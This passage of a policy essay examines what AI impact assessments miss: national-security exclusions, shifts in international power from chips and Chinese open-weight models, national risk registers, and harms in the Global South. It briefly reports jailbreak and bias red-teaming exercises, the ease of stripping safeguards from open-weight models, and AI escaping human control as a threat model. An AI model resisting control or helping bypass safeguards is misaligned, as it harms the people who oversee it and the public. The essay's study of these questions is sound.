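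| A rescue service borrows a military drone system after a flood | In | In | In |

The EU's law doesn't cover the intelligence agency's work because it is national security. An assessment of "AI in the military domain" might not cover it either, because the work needn't be military. Both could therefore leave out the case of a person whom the agency's software wrongly identified as a spy. The UN panel could discuss the problem in general, but it doesn't assess particular agencies or systems.

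National security is also difficult to separate from public security in practice, as a contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, points out. The EU Act covers ordinary policing but not national security, so whether it covers a counter-terrorism unit's operation could depend on how the government describes it.

Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, has a similar objection to the Council of Europe's treaty. In SecurityWeek, she calls its principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questions whether anyone can enforce them. The Council of Europe partly addresses this in its explanatory report, which requires security activities that interfere with human rights to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. The report also keeps dual-use systems within the treaty when their purpose isn't national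 security. But a government that decides a use concerns its national security doesn't have to apply the treaty to it, and may never publish an assessment that outsiders could check.

Military assessments can in turn overlook civilian concerns. Assessors who start from the battlefield would naturally ask whether a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether a commander can stop it, but they might not ask what happens when the manufacturer sells the same system to a police force, or how the company obtained its training photographs. *Mind the Gap* shows that a study of military AI can include such questions, since much of its argument concerns civilians whose data companies collected for advertising. Those people may live far from any war, and an assessment by an army or an advertiser probably wouldn't list them.

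## Does a national assessment see shifts in international power?

Armies that adopt AI may also change how strong their countries are compared with others. A shift in international power is a change in what a state can make other states do, or stop them from doing to it. The shift could be military, if one side gets weapons or intelligence that its rivals can't match, or economic, if one economy grows so fast that its government can outspend the rest. A government could also control something that other countries need, such as advanced chips, data centres or the best models, and threaten to withhold it.

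Shifts in international power fit poorly into an impact assessment because they needn't injure anyone. Suppose AI models improve in one country but not in its neighbor. The neighbor's hospitals and banks work as well as before, but its government has less bargaining power in the next trade dispute. The first country's government gains the power that the neighbor's loses, so assessors in the two countries could both describe the change correctly and still disagree about whether it is a risk.

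That suggests the hypothesis that national assessors treat a rival's gain as a threat and their own country's gain as a benefit. If so, they can see shifts in power except those that favour their own country. In the threshold model, a gain at home could likewise hide a loss abroad.

### Who has the chips and the models

The United Nations panel on AI gives figures for 2025 that show how few countries hold the main ingredients.

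| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The US had five times as much of this computing power as China but only 1.7 times as many notable models, so the size of its lead depends on the measure. Both measures are rough. The model count gives a frontier system the same weight as a modest one. The cluster figures leave out clusters that their owners keep secret, and they sort the rest by location rather than ownership, so a data centre that an American company runs in Malaysia would count towards the rest of the world.

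Control of the supply chain is distributed differently from computing power. The panel lists steps at which a single company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the US designs them. So even the country with three-quarters of the computing power relies on foreign companies to make more of it.

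These figures describe concentration in a single year. An assessor would need the same figures for at least two dates to detect a shift. The balance in models seems to be changing too fast for a yearly count to record.

### A rival's gain

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The committees' Republican chairmen had spent seven months investigating three of these companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

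The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The equipment was cheap and worked, so small American carriers kept buying it after Congress warned them. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They describe the free distribution of models as a Chinese strategy "to expand global dependence", and cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

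They also report that the balance itself has changed. In September 2026, an American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

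This case supports the first half of the hypothesis, since the chairmen noticed a shift in power, traced how it might work and treated it as a threat. But part of their concern would make sense in any country. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and attackers could then use it against a bank in Lagos as easily as one in Chicago.

The evidence for the second half is less direct. The chairmen's recommendations begin under the heading "Build the American Alternative". The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the committees also examined whether American strategy spares companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise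 the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

If that effort succeeds, companies in Brazil or Indonesia may come to rely on American models and find them costly to replace. The argument from the Huawei example would then apply to those countries, with the US as the foreign supplier, but a congressional committee has no obvious reason to make that argument for them.

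But the asymmetry could also come from the committees' mandates rather than the national setting. One committee covers homeland security and the other the Chinese Communist Party, so both were always likely to look for Chinese threats. Another American body with a broader mandate might have weighed both sides.

### The same models from elsewhere

The UN panel is more favourable to open weights. It says they have a "sovereignty advantage", because sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't revoke access. Of the panel's 40 members, 36 come from countries other than the US and China, though they don't represent their governments.

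The two views compare Chinese models with different alternatives, so they conflict less than they seem to. An American company could use an American model, so choosing a Chinese one adds a foreign dependency. A ministry in Peru would probably otherwise rent a closed American model over the internet, which the supplier could switch off, so downloading a Chinese model removes a dependency. Even in the American cases, the ties to Chinese developers were loose. The committees found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

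The chairmen's best reply is that later versions may be harder to get. Some new licences require big companies to negotiate their own terms with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to the country's best models. The Peruvian ministry's copy would keep working, but it might fall further behind newer models each year.

The panel acknowledges that open-weight models also have a security disadvantage, because their developers can't monitor how people use them or intervene when people misuse them. The House chairmen give the example of South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese open-source tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Open-weight models can therefore make a country both less dependent and less secure, and an assessment that covered only dependence or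 only attacks would miss one of these effects.

### A national assessment that includes its own side

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) fits the hypothesis less well. It is testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by a vice president of RAND, an American research organisation. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Its subject is international, but its reference setting is US national security.

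Two of Mitre's five problems are about how AGI could help someone other than a state. It could teach non-experts to build dangerous weapons, or it could become an independent actor that resists human control. The other three are about power between states:

- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't retaliate.
- It might gradually change what makes a country strong, for example by favouring armies that hide over armies that search, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
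- The race to build it might cause a war, even if nobody has built it yet.

The last of these includes dangers created by America's own progress. A rival that believed the US was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, and Mitre points out that the belief could matter as much as the technology. National assessors have a selfish reason to examine their own country's gains, because other governments will react to those gains.

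The advice has the same asymmetry. In the spoken version, Mitre recommends that the US government look for pathways to a wonder weapon and prepare for contingencies, including one in which "the Chinese get ahead". Mitre's examples don't include the US getting so far ahead that other countries have reason to fear it.

The main objection to planning for a wonder weapon comes from Mitre's own testimony, which cites historical research suggesting that the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AGI, a lead of a few months might be of little use to an army that takes ten years to change its equipment and training. A weapon that works only once but leaves the other side unable to respond might be an exception, because rivals would have no time to adopt anything.

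RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, later published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the stability of the whole international system. One of its questions is whether the ambiguous period before AGI would be the most dangerous. That question is unlikely to arise in a setting where the main aim is to come out ahead of rivals.

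### What national risk registers list

Many governments publish a register of the most serious risks to their country, with a likelihood and an impact for each. These registers are the most systematic national assessments, though AI is only one of the many subjects they cover.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* covers risks that "may directly affect the UK and its interests". A loss of international influence would surely affect Britain's interests, but a register suits events better than gradual changes. The July 2026 edition added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) describes AI as accelerating cyberattacks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, also from the UK government, spotlights six risks, which include a pandemic, a power cut, flooding and threats from states, but not AI.

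Britain covers AI mainly in a document separate from its risk register. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include a loss of control over AI, the minister Dan Jarvis answered that the government treated AI as a "chronic risk", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks over the medium to long term and has a geopolitical theme. Its technology risks include the dominance of global technology companies, according to BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age*. Both documents cover Britain, so the longer period probably helped the analysis include a slow change in who holds power.

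The entry on technology companies is also consistent with the own-gain hypothesis, since most of the dominant companies are foreign to Britain. This is weak support because the entry concerns companies, not their governments, and British officials might have listed it even if more of the companies were British. A proper test would compare the same kind of document from many countries, including China.

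Researchers have made that kind of comparison for catastrophes. In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023), Boyd and Wilson examined five national risk assessments and concluded that each seems to include few, if any, global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could devastate much of the world. A separate CSS report by Kevin Kohler, *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, compared nine European countries.

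Volcanoes are the clearest example of how the place causes this. Swiss assessors put the chance that an eruption would affect Switzerland at 1 in 70,000, and British assessors put theirs at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. Both asked only whether a volcano would reach their own country, so neither mentioned the greatest danger, a 1 in 625 chance of an enormous eruption elsewhere that could ruin harvests in both countries.

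Boyd and Wilson also tested how other assumptions affect the ranking of six invented risks. They varied the period (one year or 50), how much to discount future harm, whether to use a challenging or a worst-case scenario, and the decision rule. The order of priority changed in seven of eight analyses. Because the risks were invented, this shows that rankings can be this sensitive to assumptions, but doesn't establish that every real register is.

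Boyd and Wilson reject the usual defence of leaving out catastrophes, that nobody knows how likely they are, because registers already contain risks with very uncertain probabilities. For example, Swiss assessors put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020.

Neither study measured how registers treat AI, which wasn't among Kohler's five subjects (power shortages, nuclear accidents, pandemics, solar storms and eruptions). A more direct example comes from New Zealand. In *New government document on hazards*, Wilson, Kerr and Boyd criticise a draft official briefing for neglecting global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The draft covered earthquakes, tsunamis and severe weather.

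These omissions suggest that a risk that starts abroad is less likely to get onto a national list. They don't prove that registers also miss shifts in power, since such a shift isn't a catastrophe in this sense. A gap in a register also doesn't mean that the government is ignoring the subject. In October 2026 Britain announced a set of measures against AI risks, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

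### Risk to the Union market

EU law includes the setting in its definition of the risk. The EU AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, "having a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. Companies that supply such models must assess and reduce these risks "at Union level".

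On a literal reading of the Act, a model that caused banks to fail in Kenya but did not affect Europe would pose no systemic risk. Few disasters would stay that contained. An engineered pandemic, for example, would soon reach the EU, so a supplier should consider it wherever it might begin. An assessment could more easily miss shifts in power, because leverage that the US gained over Peru might have no measurable effect on the EU market. The Act's military exclusion would also cover any military part of that leverage.

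Europe's dependence on foreign models also fits the definition of systemic risk poorly, because a systemic risk has to come from a model's capabilities, while dependence comes largely from a lack of other suppliers. Lawyers could argue that a model's "reach" covers dependence, or that losing access would threaten public security. But the supplier writes the assessment and has little reason to list its own dominance as a danger of its product. The own-gain hypothesis may apply even more strongly to companies than to countries.

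### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought took the whole world as its setting and asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. It treated the US as much as China as a candidate.

The argument is about how growth changes. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one keeps the same share forever. AGI could change this by letting a country turn its output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and so more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

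*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The table applies the equation to two invented economies that don't trade. The larger starts with 60% of their combined output and grows at 3.3% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
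|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 94% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 30, so physical limits would have to break the pattern before then. But one country's economy might far outgrow the others before those limits took effect.

Trade weakens the argument. The US produces about 25% of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with each other, their 75% would outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers that plausible, since the US and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so a leading country would produce less without trade, but it might accept a temporary fall in output in exchange for lasting dominance.

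The strongest objection is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy, buy or steal discoveries that the leader had to make itself. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If an American AI system taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, the factory and the robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop this spread. Either an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips or a small group that seized power might make such an effort.

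A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the spread of technology would slow sharply by itself, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees would know the secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. This is a reasonable point about secret research, but a competitor could still buy a robot and take it apart.

This argument gives another way to judge the House chairmen's finding that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. An American assessment would treat this as theft by a rival. Someone worried about any single country dominating the world would also see the copying as one of the main things preventing that. Because the copying also spreads the ability to carry out cyberattacks, a global assessor wouldn't have to welcome it, but would have a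 benefit to weigh against the harm.

If one country did get far ahead, it might be able to make its lead permanent by claiming resources beyond the earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so far more is available in space. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. It also acknowledges that it does not consider whether other countries would go to war to prevent this. That is a large omission, because a pre-emptive attack is the kind of reaction Mitre fears.

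### Should a hospital consider the balance of power?

People assessing AI in one sector have little reason to consider shifts in international power. Neither Article 27 of the EU AI Act nor Microsoft's template has a heading for them, and a hospital choosing a translation model is trying to get dosage labels right. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes a letter about DoorDash in which the House chairmen acknowledge that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customization. Those are sensible criteria for a food delivery company. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), is harsher and expects companies to ignore security whenever that lowers the initial cost.

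There are good reasons not to ask a hospital to judge which country should be powerful. It has no expertise in this, and its managers could use geopolitics as an excuse to favour a supplier they already liked. A clinic that rejected the only model that handles its patients' language well would definitely harm them for the sake of a very small effect on world affairs.

Dependence is different, because hospitals have information that a national assessor needs. Suppose each of 300 hospitals correctly notes that it could replace its translation model within a month. If a foreign government cut off all 300 on the same day, they would compete for the same few suppliers and engineers, and replacement could take a year. No hospital can see that from its own records, and a national assessor can see it only if the hospitals have recorded which model they use, who supplies it and whether the supplier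 can withdraw it. The House chairmen found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. One of their 12 recommendations is an AI "bill of materials", in effect a list of the components in a product.

For a few sectors, an assessment has to record more than the supplier. A company that makes advanced chips, or a cloud provider that decides which countries get computing power, changes the balance of power between states through its ordinary business. An assessment of a new chip factory would miss much of the factory's effect on the world if it covered water use and local jobs but not who could buy the chips.

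## Which harms in the Global South go unseen, and from which settings?

If hospitals record their suppliers, a national assessor can count how many hospitals depend on one company. Those records won't show whether the model works in the patients' languages, or what a patient can do after a bad translation. Liz Orembo thinks that international work on AI safety mostly misses such questions. Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

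### Model risks and deployment risks

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people, help with a biological attack or act outside human control. Deployment risks depend on who uses the system, on whom, and what happens when it fails. Orembo's examples of deployment risks are credit scores that shut informal workers out of loans, digital identity schemes that citizens can't realistically refuse, automated welfare decisions with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested it in.

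Safety measures often assume what Orembo calls a safe background. For example, a government might require a company to publish a report on its model's risks. Somebody can use that report to force a change where courts work, the data protection authority has real powers, and journalists investigate. Elsewhere the same report may have no effect. So a model could pass every capability test and then, unchanged, harm people in another country.

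The countries without that background also have little influence over the tests. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test the most capable models, get access through voluntary agreements with the companies, and few of these institutes are in the Global South. Countries without an institute have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could build their own and proposes a shared one under the African Union that would involve civil society groups, which often encounter harms long before official reporting systems record them.

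Only part of this complaint is about the reference setting. Assessors in rich countries can easily take courts and journalists for granted, so that assumption does depend on the setting. But a global setting doesn't require assessors to test a model only in a laboratory. They do that because of what they chose to assess and which dangers they set out to look for. A team that went to Nairobi and asked only about biological weapons would also miss the welfare claimant.

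Orembo accepts that frontier models pose real dangers that deserve serious attention. The two kinds of risk also overlap. A model's poor Tigrinya is a property of the model, but how much harm it causes depends on whether a nurse can check the translation.

### What the UN panel found

Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. According to the United Nations, machine translation into or out of the language has turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In a statement telling patients they had received intravenous antibiotics, it changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides". The UN's scientific panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use unless somebody has adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned. The examples show that dangerous errors happen, but the panel gives no error rate, so we can't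 tell how often a clinic would encounter one.

The panel's preliminary report covers a good deal else about poorer countries:

- Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may not fit local crime. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use mobile money and a local language.
- In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.
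- Reliance on foreign software, gaps in local data and a limited capacity to recover from harm all make existing inequalities worse.
- 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.

The panel agrees with Orembo almost completely on method. It wants evaluators to examine the deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, and "not the model alone".

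Its success stories also support the argument about institutions. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because an existing care network ensured that patients got follow-up treatment. An AI assistant in a national health app made the right diagnosis in 93% of initial assessments, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. An assessment that listed only failures would miss these gains and could lead a health ministry to reject a tool that its patients need.

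Orembo acknowledges that the panel reached a similar conclusion, so the title's claim that the global agenda "cannot see" African harms is too strong. A global assessment can describe those harms if its authors look for them. But the panel covers them briefly and mostly by example, partly because it has so little evidence to draw on. It warns that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-language settings, and that economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal jobs. Policies based on those studies may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

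### Safety tests in ten languages

The charge seems stronger against the safety institutes, although they have tested models in languages of the Global South. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by public bodies from eight countries and the EU. The participants took 699 English prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated these into nine languages, producing over 6,000 more prompts, and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on both the originals and the translations. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

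On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, and safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category, so a Kenyan user's safety could depend heavily on which model an app used. Both models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

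The results don't divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Models did badly on jailbreaking in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, and in each language only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable. The automated judge also performed worse on Japanese than on any other language.

| Language | Share of answers on which the AI judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
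| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

A translated prompt keeps its original setting. In one Telugu prompt, the user asks whether a man in Yokohama is somebody's biological father, which a Telugu speaker in India is unlikely to ask. Canada's team had a related problem when judging answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer a misuse. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

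The exercise's five categories limit what it can find more than its translations do. All five concern whether a model refuses or safely handles a harmful request. When a nurse asks a model to translate a dosage label, the request is harmless and the danger is a wrong answer. The institutes could therefore test many more languages and still miss the insecticide error.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who chooses the categories in 12 African evaluation projects and the institutes' three published joint tests. In the multilingual exercise, Kenya's staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, while Singapore's institute ran the tests and built the scoring tools. For a later exercise on AI agents, Kenya's staff wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Of the three multilingual safety projects in the sample, this was the only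 one to introduce risks defined from African contexts. Singapore's institute still ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with its own tools, and the automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running models in the joint tests, and the documents don't show whether the Kenyans or the Canadians wanted to. The records therefore don't establish that rich countries shut out a poorer one.

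In late 2024, Singapore took a different approach in a regional red-teaming exercise, in which participants deliberately tried to make AI models fail. Before testing, the organisers and participants together listed the three main concerns about bias in each of nine countries, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The participants then tested four models in English and in regional languages.

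Campaign Asia, a trade publication, reports that 54 experts in language, society and culture produced 1,335 successful attacks in person. More than 300 people took part online, and the organisers confirmed 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions. The participants were trying to provoke biased answers, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary users get one. But 86.1% of the bias incidents took a single prompt, so provoking them evidently didn't require much skill.

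Letting each country name its own concerns is better than using a list from abroad. But the organisers still chose bias as the subject, so a participant who was more worried about losing a job to AI had no way to report that. The next edition, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), switched to data leaks and had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries.

### Thirteen assessments in Africa and Asia-Pacific

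Tests of a chatbot's answers reveal little about AI that estimates a coffee harvest or warns of a landslide. Eticas, which audits algorithms, assessed 13 such local systems between 2022 and 2026 with FAIR Forward, an initiative of the German development agency GIZ. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports the results.

| Country | What the systems do |
|---|---|
| Uganda | Find buildings in images to plan rural electricity; summarise public audit reports; estimate coffee yields from photographs |
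| Kenya | Forecast local weather and advise on it; help people find government services; supply data for AI in Kenyan languages |
| Ghana | Answer questions about policy for entrepreneurs; spot disease in cashew crops |
| India | Rank forests by how much carbon they store; map crops in the state of Telangana |
| Kenya and India | Advise small farmers |
| Rwanda | Detect landslides and give early warning |
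| Indonesia | Support coastal communities, using data that residents collect |

Each assessment began with a survey and a discussion of scope. The development teams shared documents, code, training data and models, then went through the system in detail with Eticas and local experts, looking for problems in the data, the model and the use of its outputs. The teams then received a report on the risks and how to reduce them, with a follow-up later.

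Most of the systems were still at an early stage, when changes are easy to make. For the Ugandan coffee tool, the assessors recommended balancing the training data better between men and women and removing farmers' identities from the records before publication. In Rwanda, they wanted the landslide maps to include population and construction data, so that the maps would reflect who is in danger now. The farming advice system in Kenya and India had good checks on factual accuracy but no structured defence against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads. It was also unclear who would be responsible for bad advice, because several organisations had supplied the data, the models and the services.

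Eticas found risks worth acting on in all 13 systems, which shows that such assessments are feasible with limited money and data. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard are describing their own organisation's work, and no second team checked it. The assessments were also lighter than full audits. Most identified what might go wrong, and there is no count of how many recommendations the teams behind the systems carried out. Those teams had volunteered for scrutiny with a funder's encouragement, so the worst systems in these countries may look quite different.

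The assessors also used a fixed list. Eticas took five categories from its own longer taxonomy: bias and fairness, privacy and confidentiality, reliability, governance, and security and misuse. All five are about whether a system works properly and treats people and their data well, so an assessment based on them can miss harms from a system that does both.

If the Indian model correctly identifies the forests that store the most carbon, the government might protect them by keeping out villagers who gather firewood there. A coffee buyer might use an accurate harvest estimate to bargain down the price. Neither of these hypothetical harms is a bias, a leak or an error. A thoughtful assessor could record them under governance, but that heading wouldn't prompt anyone to think of them. The list didn't confine the assessors completely, though. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that in several of Eticas's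 projects the most important findings concerned the institutions around the model, such as agencies without the staff to act on a warning.

One of their full audits shows how a national assessment can miss people living in the country. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for risk, and local offices got alerts about the highest-scoring 5%. The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds from the training data, yet the model scored them every month. Many migrant children lacked a national identity number, so they were probably underrepresented in the records. Foreign children were less likely than citizens to get a high score, although they may well have been in more danger.

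The model predicted whether the state would separate a child from the family, which happened to about 3 children in 1,000. It scored 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked children by risk, where 1 is perfect, but a caseworker who had heard only that score would greatly overestimate how many of the flagged children would be separated. Out of 1,000 children, the model would flag about 50. It caught 73% of the separations, so those 50 would include roughly two of the three separated children. The other 48 weren't necessarily false alarms, since many children suffer serious abuse without the state stepping in.

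Eticas delivered the audit in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI across the Global South in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. So most harms from these systems probably go unseen because nobody has assessed the systems in any setting.

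Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the safety institutes won't close this gap, since their mandates don't cover systems already in use. The joint tests are consistent with that claim. However, Galdon Clavell and Magaard also wrongly attribute the *International AI Safety Report* to the institutes.

### Mines, data labellers and scrap

AI systems can harm people who neither use them nor are scored by them. The United Nations traces the supply chain from mining through chip manufacture, data collection and labelling to the disposal of old hardware. It reports growing pressure on critical minerals and increasing electronic waste, with disproportionate effects in the Global South. Adan and colleagues note that people in the Global South also do much of the labelling, with little control over how the results are used.

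An assessment in a wealthy country can follow its instructions exactly and still leave out miners, data labellers and scrap workers abroad. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires it to identify who is likely to be affected by a system's *use*. A Belgian hospital would list its patients and nurses, but would have no reason to list a miner or a person who labelled medical images in another country. The period covered also excludes these workers, because mining and most labelling happen before the hospital's contract begins, and someone may break up the old servers for scrap years after it ends.

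Each buyer's share of the harm is also tiny. If mining for AI hardware injured 50 workers a year, a hospital with a millionth of the demand would account for 0.00005 injuries a year, too few to appear in any report.

An assessment that widens its setting to include mines has to decide how much of their harm to attribute to AI, since phones and cars use some of the same minerals. One that includes data labellers would have to count their wages as well as their working conditions, since people may prefer labelling to the alternatives.

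Although the UN panel's setting was the whole world, it could say little about the supply chain, which it lists among the gaps in the evidence. It calls for further investigation. The panel didn't overlook the problem, but it doesn't report how many people are hurt or where.

### Facebook in Myanmar

A study of one place can reveal a lot about a harm but come too late to prevent it. When Myanmar began to open up in 2011, less than 1% of its people had internet access. By 2020 about 44% did, according to Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The internet brought information and economic opportunities, but people also used online platforms to spread hate speech and disinformation, which worsened ethnic tensions and violence.

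In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove over 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Facebook commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess the company's effects on human rights in Myanmar, and published the assessment in November 2018. BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

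The narrow setting let BSR consider two facts that a worldwide average would not have shown. For many people in Myanmar, Facebook practically was the internet, and much Burmese text used a non-standard encoding, which made it harder for software to detect hate speech. The assessment covered a company's whole service, not AI specifically, but Facebook's algorithms rank the posts users see and help find the ones to remove.

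A risk is much easier to find after people have died from it, so the case is weak evidence that a place-based assessment would have predicted the violence. Lack of information was also not the only problem, because people in Myanmar had been warning Facebook about hate speech for years. An assessment in 2014 might have put those warnings in front of managers who had to answer them, or it might have been shelved, like the audit of the child-welfare model.

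### Extreme risks that local assessments miss

Abungu and colleagues worry about dangers from "highly capable AI" that Orembo's approach could overlook. They use the term for systems that can do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. Writing in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, they expected such systems within five to ten years, and AI has moved quickly in that direction since. They discuss six dangers for the Global South: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation on a new scale, deeper cultural subordination, and a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

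Many poorer countries have grown by offering cheap labour, first in factories and later in services such as telemarketing and IT support. If AI becomes cheaper than these workers, foreign companies can bring the work home and automate it. Better robots could then let them do the same with manufacturing. The exporting countries would lose income, while most of the gains would go to the countries that build and own the AI.

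Abungu and colleagues think that older problems, such as poverty, war and weak institutions, absorb these countries' attention and money. People sometimes take this as a slightly different argument, that attention to familiar AI harms hides the extreme ones. Abungu and colleagues do add that concern about AI "in a general way will not suffice", and the stronger argument follows easily from there, because a ministry whose three AI specialists spend the year on credit scores won't have anyone to study what happens if the call centres close.

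The assessments described above give that stronger version some support. All 13 of the systems that Eticas and GIZ examined belonged to projects in the countries concerned. When a foreign bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, it deploys nothing in the Philippines, so there is no local system to assess. The job losses also lie in the future, and people assessing an existing tool have little reason to consider them.

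But a poorer country could reasonably leave some extreme risks to others. AI escaping human control would threaten everyone, and the safety institutes already work on that risk with far larger budgets than most countries could afford. Few people outside Ghana will test whether a Ghanaian farming app works. The case for leaving risks to others is weaker for the economic danger and for armed conflict, where the damage depends on local conditions that the institutes don't study.

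The forecasts are also uncertain in both directions. The same technology that closes a call centre might provide decent diagnoses in a district without doctors, as the health app's results suggest. Abungu and colleagues show how the harms could come about but don't estimate how likely they are.

Orembo and the CIGI group both treat weak institutions as the reason AI could do more damage in Global South countries. They differ mainly over which period to assess, and a country with enough staff could assess both.

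### One label for more than 130 countries

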